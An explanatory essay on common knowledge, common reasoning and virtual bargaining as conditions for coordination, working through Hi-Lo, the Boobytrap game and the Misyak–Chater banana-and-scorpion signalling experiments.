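# Common knowledge and common reasoning as conditions for coordination

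## What agents must share in order to coordinate

In a coordination problem, each agent does well only if its choice fits the choices of the others. When two drivers meet on a narrow lane, for example, it hardly matters which side each takes, so long as they get past each other. Two people carrying a sofa round a corner also face a coordination problem. Chess is different because a player who prepares an attack on the king gains if her opponent fails to see it coming, so she doesn't want a common understanding of what she is doing.

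People who can talk can coordinate by agreeing on a plan. Often they cannot talk, or talking would take too long, or the plan has more details than anyone would think to mention, yet they usually still coordinate. *Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) proposes that they do this through virtual bargaining, in which each party works out what the two would have agreed if they had bargained, and then does its part. This succeeds only if both parties, thinking separately, arrive at the same imagined agreement, so it depends heavily on what they already have in common.

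### The Hi-Lo game

In the smallest useful example, two players choose between Hi and Lo at the same time, without communicating. Each receives 10 if both choose Hi and 1 if both choose Lo. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

Nearly everyone sees at once that both players should choose Hi, and experiments confirm this, even though the subjects see only the payoffs, not the helpful names. It is harder to explain why both should choose it.

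Game theorists would first look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by switching while the others stay put. Both players choosing Hi is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone falls from 10 to 0. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. (In a third equilibrium, each player picks Hi with probability 1/11, and the expected payoff is lower than in either of the others.) The equilibrium condition therefore rules out a planned mismatch but gives players no reason to prefer Hi to Lo.

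Player 1 gets 10 if both players choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ, so the best choice for her depends on what Player 2 does. If she thinks he will play Hi with probability *p*, her expected payoff is 10*p* from Hi and 1 − *p* from Lo, so she should play Hi whenever *p* is above 1/11. Although this threshold is low, she still needs some ground for her value of *p*, and his choice depends in the same way on what he expects of her. As Misyak and colleagues point out, kindness doesn't help either. A player who cares about the other's winnings still wants to match him and has to guess what he will play.

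### A gift or a look

In Hi-Lo, the payoffs at least favor one outcome. Everyday cases often give less guidance. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* (Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan, 2022) gives an example in which A passes B a copy of her latest book. (Chater, a cognitive scientist at Warwick Business School, also co-wrote *Unwritten rules* with three others.) She may be giving it to him, in which case he should thank her and keep it, or only showing it to him, in which case he should look through it, say something polite and hand it back. Either interpretation is fine if they share it. It is awkward if she meant the book as a gift and he hands it back, and worse if she only meant to show it to him and he thanks her and keeps it.

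When A gestures to B, she must predict before she acts how he will interpret the gesture. His interpretation depends on what he thinks she intends, and A, if she is sensible, will intend something she expects him to understand, so each prediction depends on the other. Chater and colleagues call this the problem of mutual prediction. It arises whether A uses a theory of how B's mind works or simulates him by imagining herself in his place, because either way her model of B must include his model of her, which in turn includes a model of B.

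A hint does not remove the circularity either. Suppose A waves the book at B casually, as if to suggest that she is offering only a quick look. This works if both take casualness as a sign of a look. But B might take it as modesty about a present, and then they have a second coordination problem on top of the first. People hand each other books every day without confusion, and Chater and colleagues stress that the puzzle is one for theorists.

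Perhaps people stop reasoning after a step or two. Behavioural economists represent this with level-k models, in which a level-0 player follows some fixed habit, a level-1 player does what is best against level 0, a level-2 player does what is best against level 1, and so on up to a modest limit. Suppose A is a second-order reasoner, who tries to do whatever she thinks B expects her to do. Working out what B expects is at least as hard as deciding what to do, which she has not yet done, so she needs a starting guess from outside the reasoning. Chater and colleagues object that the whole explanation then depends on that guess. If both parties had such a guess, they could act on it directly and skip the further reasoning, and nobody has explained why their two guesses should match.

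This objection has less force for Hi-Lo. If the level-0 player tosses a coin, the level-1 player has *p* = 1/2, far above 1/11, and plays Hi, as does every player above her. The model gives the right answer without assuming that level-0 players favour Hi. The same starting point doesn't settle the case of the book. If a matched gift and a matched look are equally good, a level-1 player who faces a coin-tosser has no reason to prefer either. One could stipulate that level-0 players read every book that changes hands as a gift, but then the coordination would come from the stipulation, as the objection predicts. Reasoning to a fixed depth helps where the payoffs already favour one of the matches, but elsewhere it needs a habit that both sides happen to have.

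Chater and colleagues prefer that both parties ask what *we* would take the situation to be, rather than what the other will think. This amounts to asking what a disinterested onlooker would conclude from the information openly shared between them. (Virtual bargaining is a version of this approach in which the question is "what would we agree?") Suppose A tells B how interested she would be in his thoughts on her new book, then signs it with a fountain pen and hands it to him. Signing the book makes sense if she is giving it to him, but is pointless if she is only letting him look at it. Any onlooker would call it a gift, so B can safely keep the book.

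### The whisper, and what "common" means

Two people can both know something without it being open enough between them to act on. Suppose C whispers to B that A is giving everyone a present, and A then casually hands B his. A and B both know it is a gift, but if B exclaims over her generosity before she signals that it is one, she will find him presumptuous.

Now suppose A overheard the whisper. Both then know about the gift, and each knows that the other knows. Chater and colleagues hold that A will still be put out if B claims the book too readily, because he doesn't know she overheard and is acting as if the matter were open between them. This is a thought experiment, and manners may explain some of A's reaction, since the giver is normally the one to announce a present, even if others have heard about it. But the example does show a difference between common knowledge and each person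 knowing that the other knows, which people usually treat as the same thing in ordinary speech.

One is shared knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, perhaps to some finite number of levels. The other is common knowledge, which has no last level. Write $K_A(p)$ for "A knows that *p*" and $K_B(p)$ for "B knows that *p*". Then define

- $E^1(p)$: both $K_A(p)$ and $K_B(p)$ hold, so everyone knows *p*;
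- $E^m(p)$: both $K_A(E^{m-1}(p))$ and $K_B(E^{m-1}(p))$ hold, so everyone knows that the level below holds;
- $C(p)$: $E^m(p)$ holds for every *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

$C(p)$ denotes common knowledge of *p*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the same iterative definition in different letters and calls shared knowledge "mutual knowledge". If *p* is "this is a gift", the plain whisper produces $E^1(p)$ but not $E^2(p)$, because A does not know that B knows *p*. The overheard whisper produces $E^2(p)$ but not $E^3(p)$, because B does not know that A knows that B knows *p*.

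The higher levels of knowledge can affect what people do, as an old puzzle shows. The mathematician J. E. Littlewood published a version of it in 1953. Two of the guests at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and no guest can see her own face. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. Every guest already knows that someone is messy, because each can see a messy face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy guests reach for a napkin at the second. Each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and would have known at the first ring that she herself was messy.

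Before the announcement, neither messy guest could be sure that the other saw any sauce, so neither could begin the inference. With *k* messy guests, the messy ones reach for their napkins at the *k*th ring. Without the cook's announcement, the guests have only *k* − 1 levels of shared knowledge, which is never enough for them to work out that they are messy. Any finite number of levels is therefore too few when enough guests are messy. This result assumes that the guests reason perfectly, which real people generally do not.

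### Common ground and common reasoning

Nobody reasons through an endless list of levels of knowledge, and psychologists mostly use a looser idea called common ground, which is what the parties to an interaction jointly take for granted. Chater and colleagues follow the psychologist Herbert Clark in holding that people recognise the kinds of situation that make a fact obvious to everyone involved, such as an object in plain view of both or a lesson every schoolchild gets, rather than building common ground from private knowledge one level at a time. For example, A assumes it is common ground between her and B that Paris is the capital of France. If she ever needs the claim that B knows that she knows it, she can derive it from that assumption.

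A conclusion is in common ground only if its premises are. Suppose A has found out, without B's knowledge, that B comes from New Zealand. She can infer that he knows the name of its prime minister, and she is very likely right, but B cannot tell that she has inferred it. If he tells her where he is from, both can make the same inference, and each can rely on it.

These ideas are fairly recent. David Hume came close to them in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), where he argued that people can coordinate only if all of them know what behaviour to expect from one another, which is the first level of the definition above. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a man who loses his wife in a department store when the two have not arranged where to meet. He thought they would probably find each other, because each would look for a place so obvious that it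 is sure to be obvious to both. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969) and used it to explain conventions, including those of language. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge in terms of sets. He used this definition to prove that two people who begin with the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree, meaning that if their present probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris Friedell preceded both Lewis and Aumann with a technical report in 1967, although Aumann often gets the credit for the first workable mathematical treatment.

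Lewis also assumed that the parties know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusions from an open fact as she does. Common reasoning consists of inferences that every party would make and can expect the others to make. Coordination requires it in addition to common knowledge. In the department store example, the husband and wife might have common knowledge that they both love cappuccino, that there is a coffee bar on the second floor, and that there is a lost-property desk on the first. He reasons that they would both drift towards the coffee bar. She reasons that the lost-property desk is the place to find a lost husband, and ends up waiting there alone. Her inference is otherwise sound, but it is idiosyncratic because he is unlikely to make it too.

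### Chater's claim

In *How could we make a social robot?*, Chater (2023) applied these requirements to virtual bargaining, arguing that simulated bargaining can rest only on common knowledge and common reasoning. If an agent uses private information (something the other party does not know, or does not know to be known), or a clever inference that only she is likely to spot, she will simulate a different bargain from the other agent's, and coordination may fail. Chater also argued that two agents will find it very hard to assess what the right common basis is, and raised this as an obstacle for artificial intelligence. Human beings can assume a great deal about one another because they have the same design and similar upbringings, whereas a machine would have to learn all this or have its builders laboriously put it in.

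An example from Misyak and colleagues illustrates the role of common knowledge. A despot and her servant have to carry a table, and the paint is still wet at the end where the despot is standing. If the wet paint were common knowledge between them, he would go round and lift that end without a word. But if only the servant has noticed the paint, their common knowledge still implies that the despot should take the end nearest her, so she will. The servant's private knowledge is accurate and relevant, but it can't help them coordinate until he shares it.

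Read strictly, though, the word "only" makes the claim stronger than this supports. Private information does harm when it would change the answer, and often it would not. A player in Hi-Lo may know many secrets about her partner and still play Hi, as he will. Chater could reply that a bargain does not *depend* on information that leaves it unchanged. That is reasonable, but it reduces the first half of his claim to the point that a premise the other party lacks is risky to the extent that it changes the conclusion. The two halves are also in tension. If coordination needs a common basis, and such a basis is so hard to assess, it is odd that people coordinate as easily as they do. Chater's answer is that people treat what they know as common by default, then try to remove whatever they can tell is private.

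Others deny that even a settled convention needs common knowledge, a question philosophers and economists have debated since the early 2000s. Hi-Lo illustrates why someone might doubt the requirement. A player has reason to choose Hi as long as she thinks the probability that the other player will choose Hi is greater than one in eleven, and she can think this without an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

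## Two diners and one seat with a view: how simulated bargaining works

Two diners, A and B, arrive at a small square table in a restaurant by the sea. One chair faces the water, and the chair opposite has no view. The other two chairs face each other, each with a partial view from the side. The table is so small that the diners must sit opposite each other, so either one gets the full view and the other gets none, or both get a partial view. Chater and colleagues use this example because, unlike in Hi-Lo, the diners must coordinate while their interests partly conflict. Each would like the chair with the best view, but both also want to avoid an awkward scramble for it.

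### From common ground to a chair

If A and B could discuss the matter frankly, they would probably settle it in a few seconds. To simulate that discussion, A, as a virtual bargainer, begins with their common ground: the four chairs, the view from each, and what anyone would suppose about how much the two of them care. She then discards any arrangement that one diner could exploit, that is, any in which one could gain, given what the other is doing, by switching to something that leaves the other worse off. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, call the remaining arrangements "feasible agreements". She picks the best of these by some theory of bargaining and takes the chair it gives her. B does the same. If both started from the same common ground and used the same theory, they end up opposite each other.

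Misyak and Chater provisionally use the Nash bargaining solution to choose among feasible agreements. John Nash derived this rule from a few simple axioms in 1950. (The Nash equilibrium is a separate idea of his.) The rule selects the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is what a party gets beyond what she would have had if the bargaining failed. Other theories of bargaining could replace it in the procedure and can select different agreements.

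Chater and colleagues describe the diners' payoffs only as high, medium and low. The numbers below are illustrative, with a failure to coordinate worth 0 to both diners.

| Arrangement | Ordinary tastes (A, B) | Product | A rarely sees the sea, B is a local (A, B) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the view | 10, 1 | 10 | 30, 3 | 90 |
| Both take side chairs | 6, 6 | 36 | 8, 4 | 32 |
| B takes the view | 1, 10 | 10 | 1, 5 | 5 |

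With ordinary tastes, both diners should take side chairs. All three arrangements are feasible, since a diner who abandons the agreed chair gets 0, so the bargaining rule does all the work. (It does not settle which of them takes which side chair. Presumably each takes the nearer one, which both can see.)

Now suppose that A lives in the middle of a continent and hasn't seen the sea for years, while B lives in the town and sees it every day. The best agreement gives A the view. Because the rule multiplies gains, proportional changes in them matter. Moving A from the view to a side chair would cut A's gain by about three quarters, from 30 to 8, and raise B's by only a third, from 3 to 4.

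### When the diners use different values

Suppose A reasons from her real values and B, who knows nothing of her history, reasons from ordinary tastes. A sits down facing the sea and expects B to sit opposite. B heads for a side chair and expects A to take the other. Each has applied the procedure correctly, but they have simulated different bargains, so both get 0.

Chater and colleagues argue that the trouble can remain even after B learns about A's history. In their version, the diners are business rivals who do not particularly like each other, and each has quietly researched the other's background. Both therefore know that A has the stronger claim to the view, but neither knows what the other has found out, as with the whispered news of the gift. If A now rushes to the good chair, Chater and colleagues expect B to react with consternation, even though he knows exactly why she wants it.

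If both diners reason from A's real history, she gets the view, and if both ignore it, they take the side chairs. Either way they sit down smoothly, but they collide if one uses the history and the other doesn't. So the diners have a second coordination problem, about which facts to reason from, and knowing the facts doesn't solve it. The rule that each should use only what is in common ground does solve it, but A then gets 8 when she could have had 30.

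B also has a reason to keep quiet about his research. He gets 4 from a side chair and only 3 from the chair with no view, so he benefits if A's history stays out of the bargain. While his knowledge is private, he can act as though he lacked it. He loses that option if A says, as they walk to the table, that she hasn't seen the sea for twenty years. Chater and colleagues give a remark like this as an example of how people avoid a clash. It works because it makes the fact common knowledge, so both must reason from it.

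The prohibition on private information is harder to defend as a rule for A alone. Suppose she thinks B will either give way to her or take a side chair. If he gives way with probability *q*, she expects 30*q* from the good chair and 8(1 − *q*) from a side chair, so she should take the view whenever *q* is above about 0.21. B should give way only if he thinks she is at least 57 per cent likely to take the view. A might therefore sensibly gamble on a fact that isn't in common ground, though B would be right to sit at the side. Chater and colleagues would presumably also count the embarrassment of a collision, which would raise A's threshold, but on these numbers the case against using private information depends on how bad a collision is.

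### Bosses, friends and gangsters

Power affects simulated bargaining through what each party stands to lose without an agreement. Chater and colleagues imagine a gangster and his frightened side-kick approaching the same table. The gangster walks straight to the best chair and the side-kick to the worst, because both can see that a real negotiation would end that way.

The Nash rule gives this result even if the two have identical tastes of 10, 6 and 1. Suppose that failure is worth 5 to the gangster, who can eat elsewhere, and −20 to the side-kick, who fears a beating. The product of their gains over failure is then (10 − 5) × (1 + 20) = 105 if the gangster takes the view, and (6 − 5) × (6 + 20) = 26 if they take the side chairs. The gangster would refuse to let the side-kick have the view, since that gives him less than failure does.

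A chief executive dining with a new employee will probably also get the view without discussion. She can reopen the bargain to her own disadvantage by edging towards a side chair, but Chater and colleagues think it would be a gaffe for the employee to reopen it. Two good friends take the side chairs because neither will be happy if the other does badly. Two near-strangers who want to make a good impression don't care much how the other fares, but they also take the side chairs because they lack enough common ground to settle on an unequal arrangement.

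These verdicts are plausible, but the theory is quite flexible in how it reaches them. Power, friendship, politeness and need can all affect the imagined negotiation, and Chater and colleagues accept that the list of relevant factors has no limit. They claim precise predictions only where common ground is well defined, as in a laboratory game whose payoffs every player can see.

### The Boobytrap game

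Misyak and Chater designed such a game by adding a move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 30 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 10. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

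The extra move is to set a boobytrap. A player who sets one gets 1 less than she would have got by cooperating. The other player gets −100 if he defects, and otherwise gets what he would have got if she had cooperated.

Standard game theory predicts that the trap will make no difference. Setting it always yields 1 less than cooperating, so a player who cares only about her own payoff will never do it. Her partner can work this out, so the trap doesn't deter defection. That leaves the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players defect and get 20 each.

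Two virtual bargainers should do better. They would like to agree to cooperate, but that agreement isn't feasible, because either could gain 10 by defecting and leave the other worse off. An agreement that both set traps is feasible and gives each 29. A player who knows that her partner has set a trap could drop her own and save a point, but her partner would still get 29, so this does not count as exploitation. The agreement has a Nash product of 9 × 9 = 81, measured against the 20 that each gets from mutual defection.

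They can do better still by setting traps only occasionally. If a player cooperates with probability *p* and otherwise sets a trap, her partner expects 40*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from defecting and 30 from cooperating. Defecting is worse than cooperating once *p* falls below 13/14, so a trap about one time in fourteen is enough to deter it, and each player then expects almost 30.

Misyak and Chater ran an experiment with eighteen University of Warwick students in one session at networked computers. Each student had a new anonymous partner in every game, chose between unlabelled buttons and saw the result afterwards. The students first played 80 games in which each player had only two of the three moves, then ten rounds of the full game. They earned £5 plus up to £7, depending on their payoff in one game picked at random.

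In the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, players defected 92.5 per cent of the time. When the partner could set a trap, players who had to choose between cooperating and defecting cooperated 86.1 per cent of the time. In the full game, players cooperated in 69.4 per cent of choices, set a trap in 21.7 per cent and defected in 8.9 per cent. Mutual defection, the only Nash equilibrium outcome, never occurred in 90 pairings.

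Standard theory plainly fails here, but it is less clear that virtual bargaining explains the result. The students set traps about three times as often as the best bargain requires. Misyak and Chater count any rate above one in fourteen as consistent with their account, which is a generous test. Some players may have enjoyed seeing a defector lose 100, and would have given up a point for it without thinking of any agreement. For later work, Misyak and Chater suggest replacing the partner's choice with a coin toss. Because no one can bargain with a coin, virtual bargainers should mostly stop setting traps, while players who care only about how the payoffs are divided should keep setting them.

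They also consider whether the traps were mistakes. In models of noisy choice, the more points a worse option loses them, the less often players choose it, and they never choose it more often than the better one. A weaker trap, which left a defector with 25, would separate the two explanations. By the same arithmetic as before, it deters defection only if players set it more than two-thirds of the time, and noise cannot produce that. Misyak and Chater didn't run this version either, but their data count against noise. Players set a trap in only 0.3 per cent of choices when the partner was unable to defect and the trap was useless, compared with 32.5 per cent when the partner could defect. Setting a trap loses a player 1 point in both cases, so equally careless players should have set it about equally often.

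The eighteen players were in one room and played 90 games, so learning may also have played a part, although defection was below 25 per cent the first time players met the two-move trap games. The experimenters also supplied the common ground by showing everyone the same payoffs on the screen. The experiment therefore provides evidence about which agreements people simulate when they start from the same facts, but little about how they find out which facts they share.

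Misyak and Chater acknowledge that virtual bargaining does not explain why people often cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Chater and colleagues later extended the approach to longer exchanges and relaxed the test for an acceptable agreement. In one version of the Centipede game, two players take ten alternating turns. On each turn, a player either ends the game or gives up $1 so that the other receives $3. The player on the last turn gains nothing by paying. Knowing this, the player on the turn before has no reason to pay either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so standard theory predicts that nobody pays.

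If both players pay every time, each gives up $5 and receives $15, for a net gain of $10. The last player can cheat by keeping her final dollar, which leaves her partner with $7. By the 2014 definition this agreement is not feasible, since she gains at his expense. Chater and colleagues accept it anyway, because even if she breaks it, his $7 is far better than nothing. This change is sensible, but it makes "what we would agree" depend on which test the parties apply, and they would have to share that test too.

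### What would be best for us?

Virtual bargaining is closely related to team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separately. A team reasoner asks "What do we want?" and then "What should I do to play my part?" In Hi-Lo, both choosing Hi is best for the pair, so each player chooses Hi. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, stress that team reasoning changes who is deciding, rather than how much each player cares about the other. Each player evaluates the pair's joint plans directly instead of starting from a guess at the other's move.

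In the simplest form of team reasoning, the team aims for the largest total payoff. At the restaurant table this gives the same answers as virtual bargaining. With ordinary tastes, the diners take the side chairs, because that gives a total of 12, compared with 11 if either of them takes the seat with the view. With A's stronger preference, she gets the view, because that gives a total of 33, compared with 12 for the side chairs and 6 if B gets the view.

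The theories give different answers when a large total comes with an unfair split. Misyak and Chater compare an agreement worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other with one worth 5 to each. A team that adds payoffs would choose the first, which totals 11 rather than 10. Real bargainers would choose the second, because the disadvantaged player would never accept the first. The second also has the higher Nash product, 25 rather than 10. Likewise, if the gangster's side-kick is poor, giving the side-kick a stolen watch might add most to their total wellbeing, but no one who knew the pair would expect the side-kick to keep it.

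Adding payoffs also requires a common unit for two people's satisfaction. If we multiply all of A's ordinary values by ten, which changes only the scale on which we measure her tastes, the totals become 101, 66 and 20, and A gets the view. The Nash products become 100, 360 and 100, so the side chairs still win. But team reasoners need not add payoffs, and in Sugden's version they don't. He asks what terms it would be rational for each person to accept if all could be sure of the others' compliance, which is quite close to virtual bargaining.

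Sugden requires a team reasoner to have assurance that the others are reasoning as a team too, but Bacharach does not. In Bacharach's theory, each player has some probability ω of thinking in terms of "we", and a team reasoner takes that probability into account when she looks for the plan with the best expected result for the group. This can lead her to make a sacrifice that no one returns. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 5 to a lone defector, 0 to the cooperator and 1 each for mutual defection, a team reasoner who judges outcomes by the sum of the payoffs will cooperate even if she is certain that her partner will defect, because the payoffs total 5 if she cooperates and 2 if she defects.

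### An agreement nobody made

Gold and Colman accept that players in Hi-Lo can see what they would agree on, but object that this gives neither of them a reason to do it. They take the point from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's reply to John Rawls, who had defended certain principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they did not know their own place in society. In *The Original Position* (1973), Dworkin argued that a contract people had really made would be a powerful argument for holding them to its terms, but that it isn't obvious why one they merely would have made should count. As Gold and Colman quote him, such a contract is "no contract at all". They conclude that a virtual bargainer has no rational grounds to expect the other player to do her part.

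The best reply is that an agreement doesn't have to bind anyone in a coordination problem. If A and B had agreed aloud to take the side chairs, B would go to his because he expected A to go to hers, even if he thought promises were worthless. The conversation matters because it gives him that expectation. Simulating the conversation can give him the same expectation, provided that he has grounds to think A will simulate it too and act on the result. He then uses the hypothetical agreement to predict her choice, and that prediction is his reason for acting.

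A should do her part only if B will do his, and imagining the bargain in more detail cannot establish that he will. The problem of mutual prediction therefore returns. Chater and colleagues describe the move from "we would agree to this" to doing it as the decisive step. If anything justifies that step, it is evidence that people do act on simulated agreements.

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) reviews some evidence for simulated bargaining as part of a wider theory in which moral judgement approximates what people would negotiate if they had the time. In one experiment, two players could earn unequal rewards if they coordinated, without talking, on which of them would press a button. They could tacitly let the roll of a coloured die decide. Both the players' choices and onlookers' moral judgements depended on whether the die made a tacit agreement possible, and onlookers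 thought worse of the same act when it broke one. In another study, Le Pargneux and the psychologist Fiery Cushman wrote twelve scenarios in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant for their mutual benefit, such as travelling to a client's office. Across five experiments, participants' moral judgements favoured whoever had more bargaining power, much as the gangster example would suggest.

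Le Pargneux now distinguishes "fully-fledged" virtual bargaining, in which someone imagines offers and counter-offers, from a "minimal" kind, in which she goes straight to the likely outcome, perhaps without conscious thought. He thinks the evidence supports the minimal kind. The results don't show that people rehearse a negotiation in their heads, and he leaves open how far they do. In many cases, a simple habit of splitting things evenly would produce much the same results. Several of the studies come from Le Pargneux, Chater and their collaborators, so independent replications would be valuable.

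The reply therefore succeeds for coordination problems, but only for agents who have reason to think that their partners simulate agreements and act on them. People who grew up among others who do this have inductive grounds for expecting it to continue. Two perfectly rational strangers with no such experience would gain nothing from knowing what they would have agreed. Gold and Colman's theory has a similar gap. It specifies what a player should do once she identifies with the group, but Gold and Colman doubt that anyone can show it is instrumentally rational to identify with the group, and they think a moral argument is more promising. In most versions of the theory, she also needs some idea of whether her partner identifies with the group.

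The reply does not work for the Boobytrap agreement. A player who is certain that her partner will set a trap still does better to cooperate without setting one, which saves her a point, so expecting him to keep the agreement gives her no reason to keep it herself. If both players do this, no traps are set and defecting becomes the better choice again. To keep setting traps, she would have to feel bound by the agreement, and Dworkin denied that hypothetical contracts have this binding force. Chater and colleagues hold that entering a tacit agreement involves a sense of obligation. They describe a real case in which one person tidies another's garden every week and receives a bottle of wine each time. The gardener doesn't drink wine, and the bottles pile up, but he feels obliged to carry on. The case suggests that people do feel bound by agreements they never made aloud. But those two had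 dealt with each other for months, whereas the players in the Boobytrap game were anonymous and changed partners every round.

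## Bananas and scorpions: a signal whose meaning depends on what both players know

In the Boobytrap experiment, both players could see everything that mattered, so it couldn't test what people do when one knows more than the other. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) removed the conflict of interest and varied, from trial to trial, what both players knew. Two players look for bananas and try to avoid scorpions in three closed boxes, and one can help the other only by putting a token on a box.

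The sender can see into the boxes, but only the receiver can open them. She moves first and may place a token on any box. He then puts an axe on each box he wants to open, and both players see what was inside. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which box holds which. In half the trials, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver. Both players can see the wall and work out what it hides.

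Each scene had one or two bananas, one or two tokens, one or two axes, and a wall or no wall. All sixteen combinations came up equally often, so a receiver who couldn't see the shadows had no reason to think two bananas were more likely than one.

In the first experiment, 22 University of Warwick students played 64 trials after four practice rounds. Each was the sender in half the trials and the receiver in the other half. The computer randomly and anonymously re-paired them on every trial, so no pair could build up a private code. Everyone received a flat £10, and the boxes carried no points. Chater later described a version with points, in which both players gain points for a banana and lose many more for a scorpion. The calculations below use 1 point for a banana and −3 for a scorpion.

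### Six codes for one banana

Suppose there is one banana and one token, and both players can see the shadows. The banana can be in any of three boxes, and the token can go on any of them. Any code that gives each banana position a different token position lets the receiver find the banana every time, and there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes. In the first, the token goes on the banana's box. In the second, it goes on the next box to the right, and in the third, on the next box to the left, wrapping around at the end of the row. Each of the other three codes has a different special box. If the banana is in the special box, the token goes on that box. Otherwise, the token goes on the box that is neither special nor holding the banana.

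All six codes earn 1 point, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. If each player picked a code at random, the receiver would find the banana one time in three, no more often than without a token. In the experiment, senders marked the banana on 95 to 100 per cent of the trials with one banana and one token.

Chater's explanation is that the players would have agreed on this code if they could have talked. The code is easy to state, hard to confuse, and works for any number of boxes. With ten boxes there are 3,628,800 one-to-one codes, and marking the banana is still the obvious one. Chater argues that the number of possible codes hardly matters as long as both players have the same biases about which to consider first. The biases don't have to be good. Two players who both thought first of "the next box to the right" would do just as well, but a player with an excellent code would do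 badly if her partner had a different one.

Putting a token on a box is much like pointing at it, which helps the players. Misyak and colleagues say their players started with no iconic or ready-made mapping, which seems too strong, since nobody had to work out which box a token referred to. Learners without this advantage need far longer. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) describes a sender and a receiver who first choose at random, then become more likely to repeat whatever succeeds. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, they almost certainly end up with a working code, but only through repeated play. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O’Connor and colleagues (2015) found that small groups of people could quickly develop such codes, but were less likely to when there were more than two states to signal. The students almost always chose the same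 code even though the banana could be in three places.

### Why two bananas reverse the meaning

Suppose there are two bananas and one scorpion, with one token and two axes. If the token marks a banana, the receiver can safely open that box, but he can't tell which of the others holds the second banana. The sender can do better by signalling where the scorpion is. The scorpion can be in any of the three boxes, so there are again six one-to-one codes, and the simplest is to put the token on the scorpion's box. The receiver then opens the two unmarked boxes, and both players earn 2 points instead of 1.

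This works only if he expects it. Their points depend on both choices:

| | Receiver opens the marked box | Receiver opens both unmarked boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marks a banana | 1 | −2 |
| Sender marks the scorpion | −3 | 2 |

As in Hi-Lo, there are two ways to match and one is better, but here a mismatch brings a loss. Let *r* be the probability that the receiver will open the unmarked boxes. The sender's expected payoff is 2*r* − 3(1 − *r*) from marking the scorpion and (1 − *r*) − 2*r* from marking a banana, so she should mark the scorpion only if *r* is above 1/2. This threshold is the same whatever the values of a banana and a scorpion. In Hi-Lo, a player should choose the better option if the other player is more than 1/11 likely to choose it, but the sender here needs fairly good grounds for thinking that the receiver will work out the better code.

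Senders marked the scorpion on 91 per cent of these trials. All their practice rounds had one banana, which would have encouraged them to mark the banana instead. Marking the scorpion was the most common choice even on the first trial of this kind, and receivers' first responses matched it. When senders had two tokens, they marked both bananas 98 per cent of the time, so the second banana alone didn't cause the switch to marking the scorpion.

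A sender can still choose a code that is too clever. Suppose she puts the token on the banana just to the right of the scorpion, or on the leftmost banana if the scorpion is last. This is another of the six codes, and a receiver who knew it could find both bananas. It even has an advantage over marking the scorpion, because a receiver who takes the token as simple pointing still gets a banana. But a receiver who expects her to mark the scorpion will open the two unmarked boxes and find one banana and one scorpion. They score −2, when marking the scorpion would have given them 2. Both players had all the common knowledge they needed, but they lost 4 points because her reasoning was idiosyncratic.

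### A wall and a missing axe

Misyak and colleagues then changed the scene but kept the contents of the boxes the same. Every row of the table below has two bananas and one scorpion, and the figures are the percentage of choices in which senders marked the scorpion. The second experiment, described later, used the same scenes without live play.

| Scene | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
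| Two tokens, two axes, no wall | 2 | 0 |
| One token, two axes, no wall | 91 | 56 |
| One token, two axes, wall | 48 | 23 |
| One token, one axe, no wall | 32 | 38 |

With the wall up, the sender knows there are two bananas and the receiver doesn't. If she always marked the odd one out, he couldn't tell whether the marked box held the only banana or the only scorpion. Marking a banana earns 1 point in either case, so the two would agree to do that. If she marks the scorpion anyway, she is relying on private information. The receiver has no reason to expect this, and if he opens the marked box they get −3 instead of 1.

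The wall cut scorpion-marking from 91 per cent to 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 62). Misyak and colleagues conclude that the senders weren't reasoning only from their own point of view, because they would then have used their private knowledge of the number of bananas. But senders still marked the scorpion in almost half of these choices, as if the receiver could see the shadows too. Misyak and colleagues had expected the wall to make some trials harder, because earlier studies suggested that people struggle to separate what they know from what is common ground. If people treat what they know as common by default, as Chater holds, the result suggests that they often fail to exclude what only they know, even when the wall is in plain view.

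The wall is a rough test of whether people need common knowledge, because the receiver lacks even the first level of knowledge. He doesn't know how many bananas there are, so a sender could mark a banana after considering only whether he knew the number. A more precise test would let the receiver glimpse the shadows through a gap in the wall without the sender's knowledge. Both would then know the number, but she wouldn't know that he knew it, much as with the whispered news of the gift. Neither experiment included this condition.

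In the one-axe trials, both players still know that there are two bananas. The only change is that the receiver can open just one box, a limit both players can openly see. If they share a code, they earn 1 point whether the token marks a banana or the scorpion, so they no longer have a reason to prefer marking the scorpion. Senders marked a banana on 68 per cent of these trials. About a third of choices still marked the scorpion, which does no harm if the receiver follows the same code. If he thinks the token marks a banana, they lose 4 points.

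### Signals sent to nobody in particular

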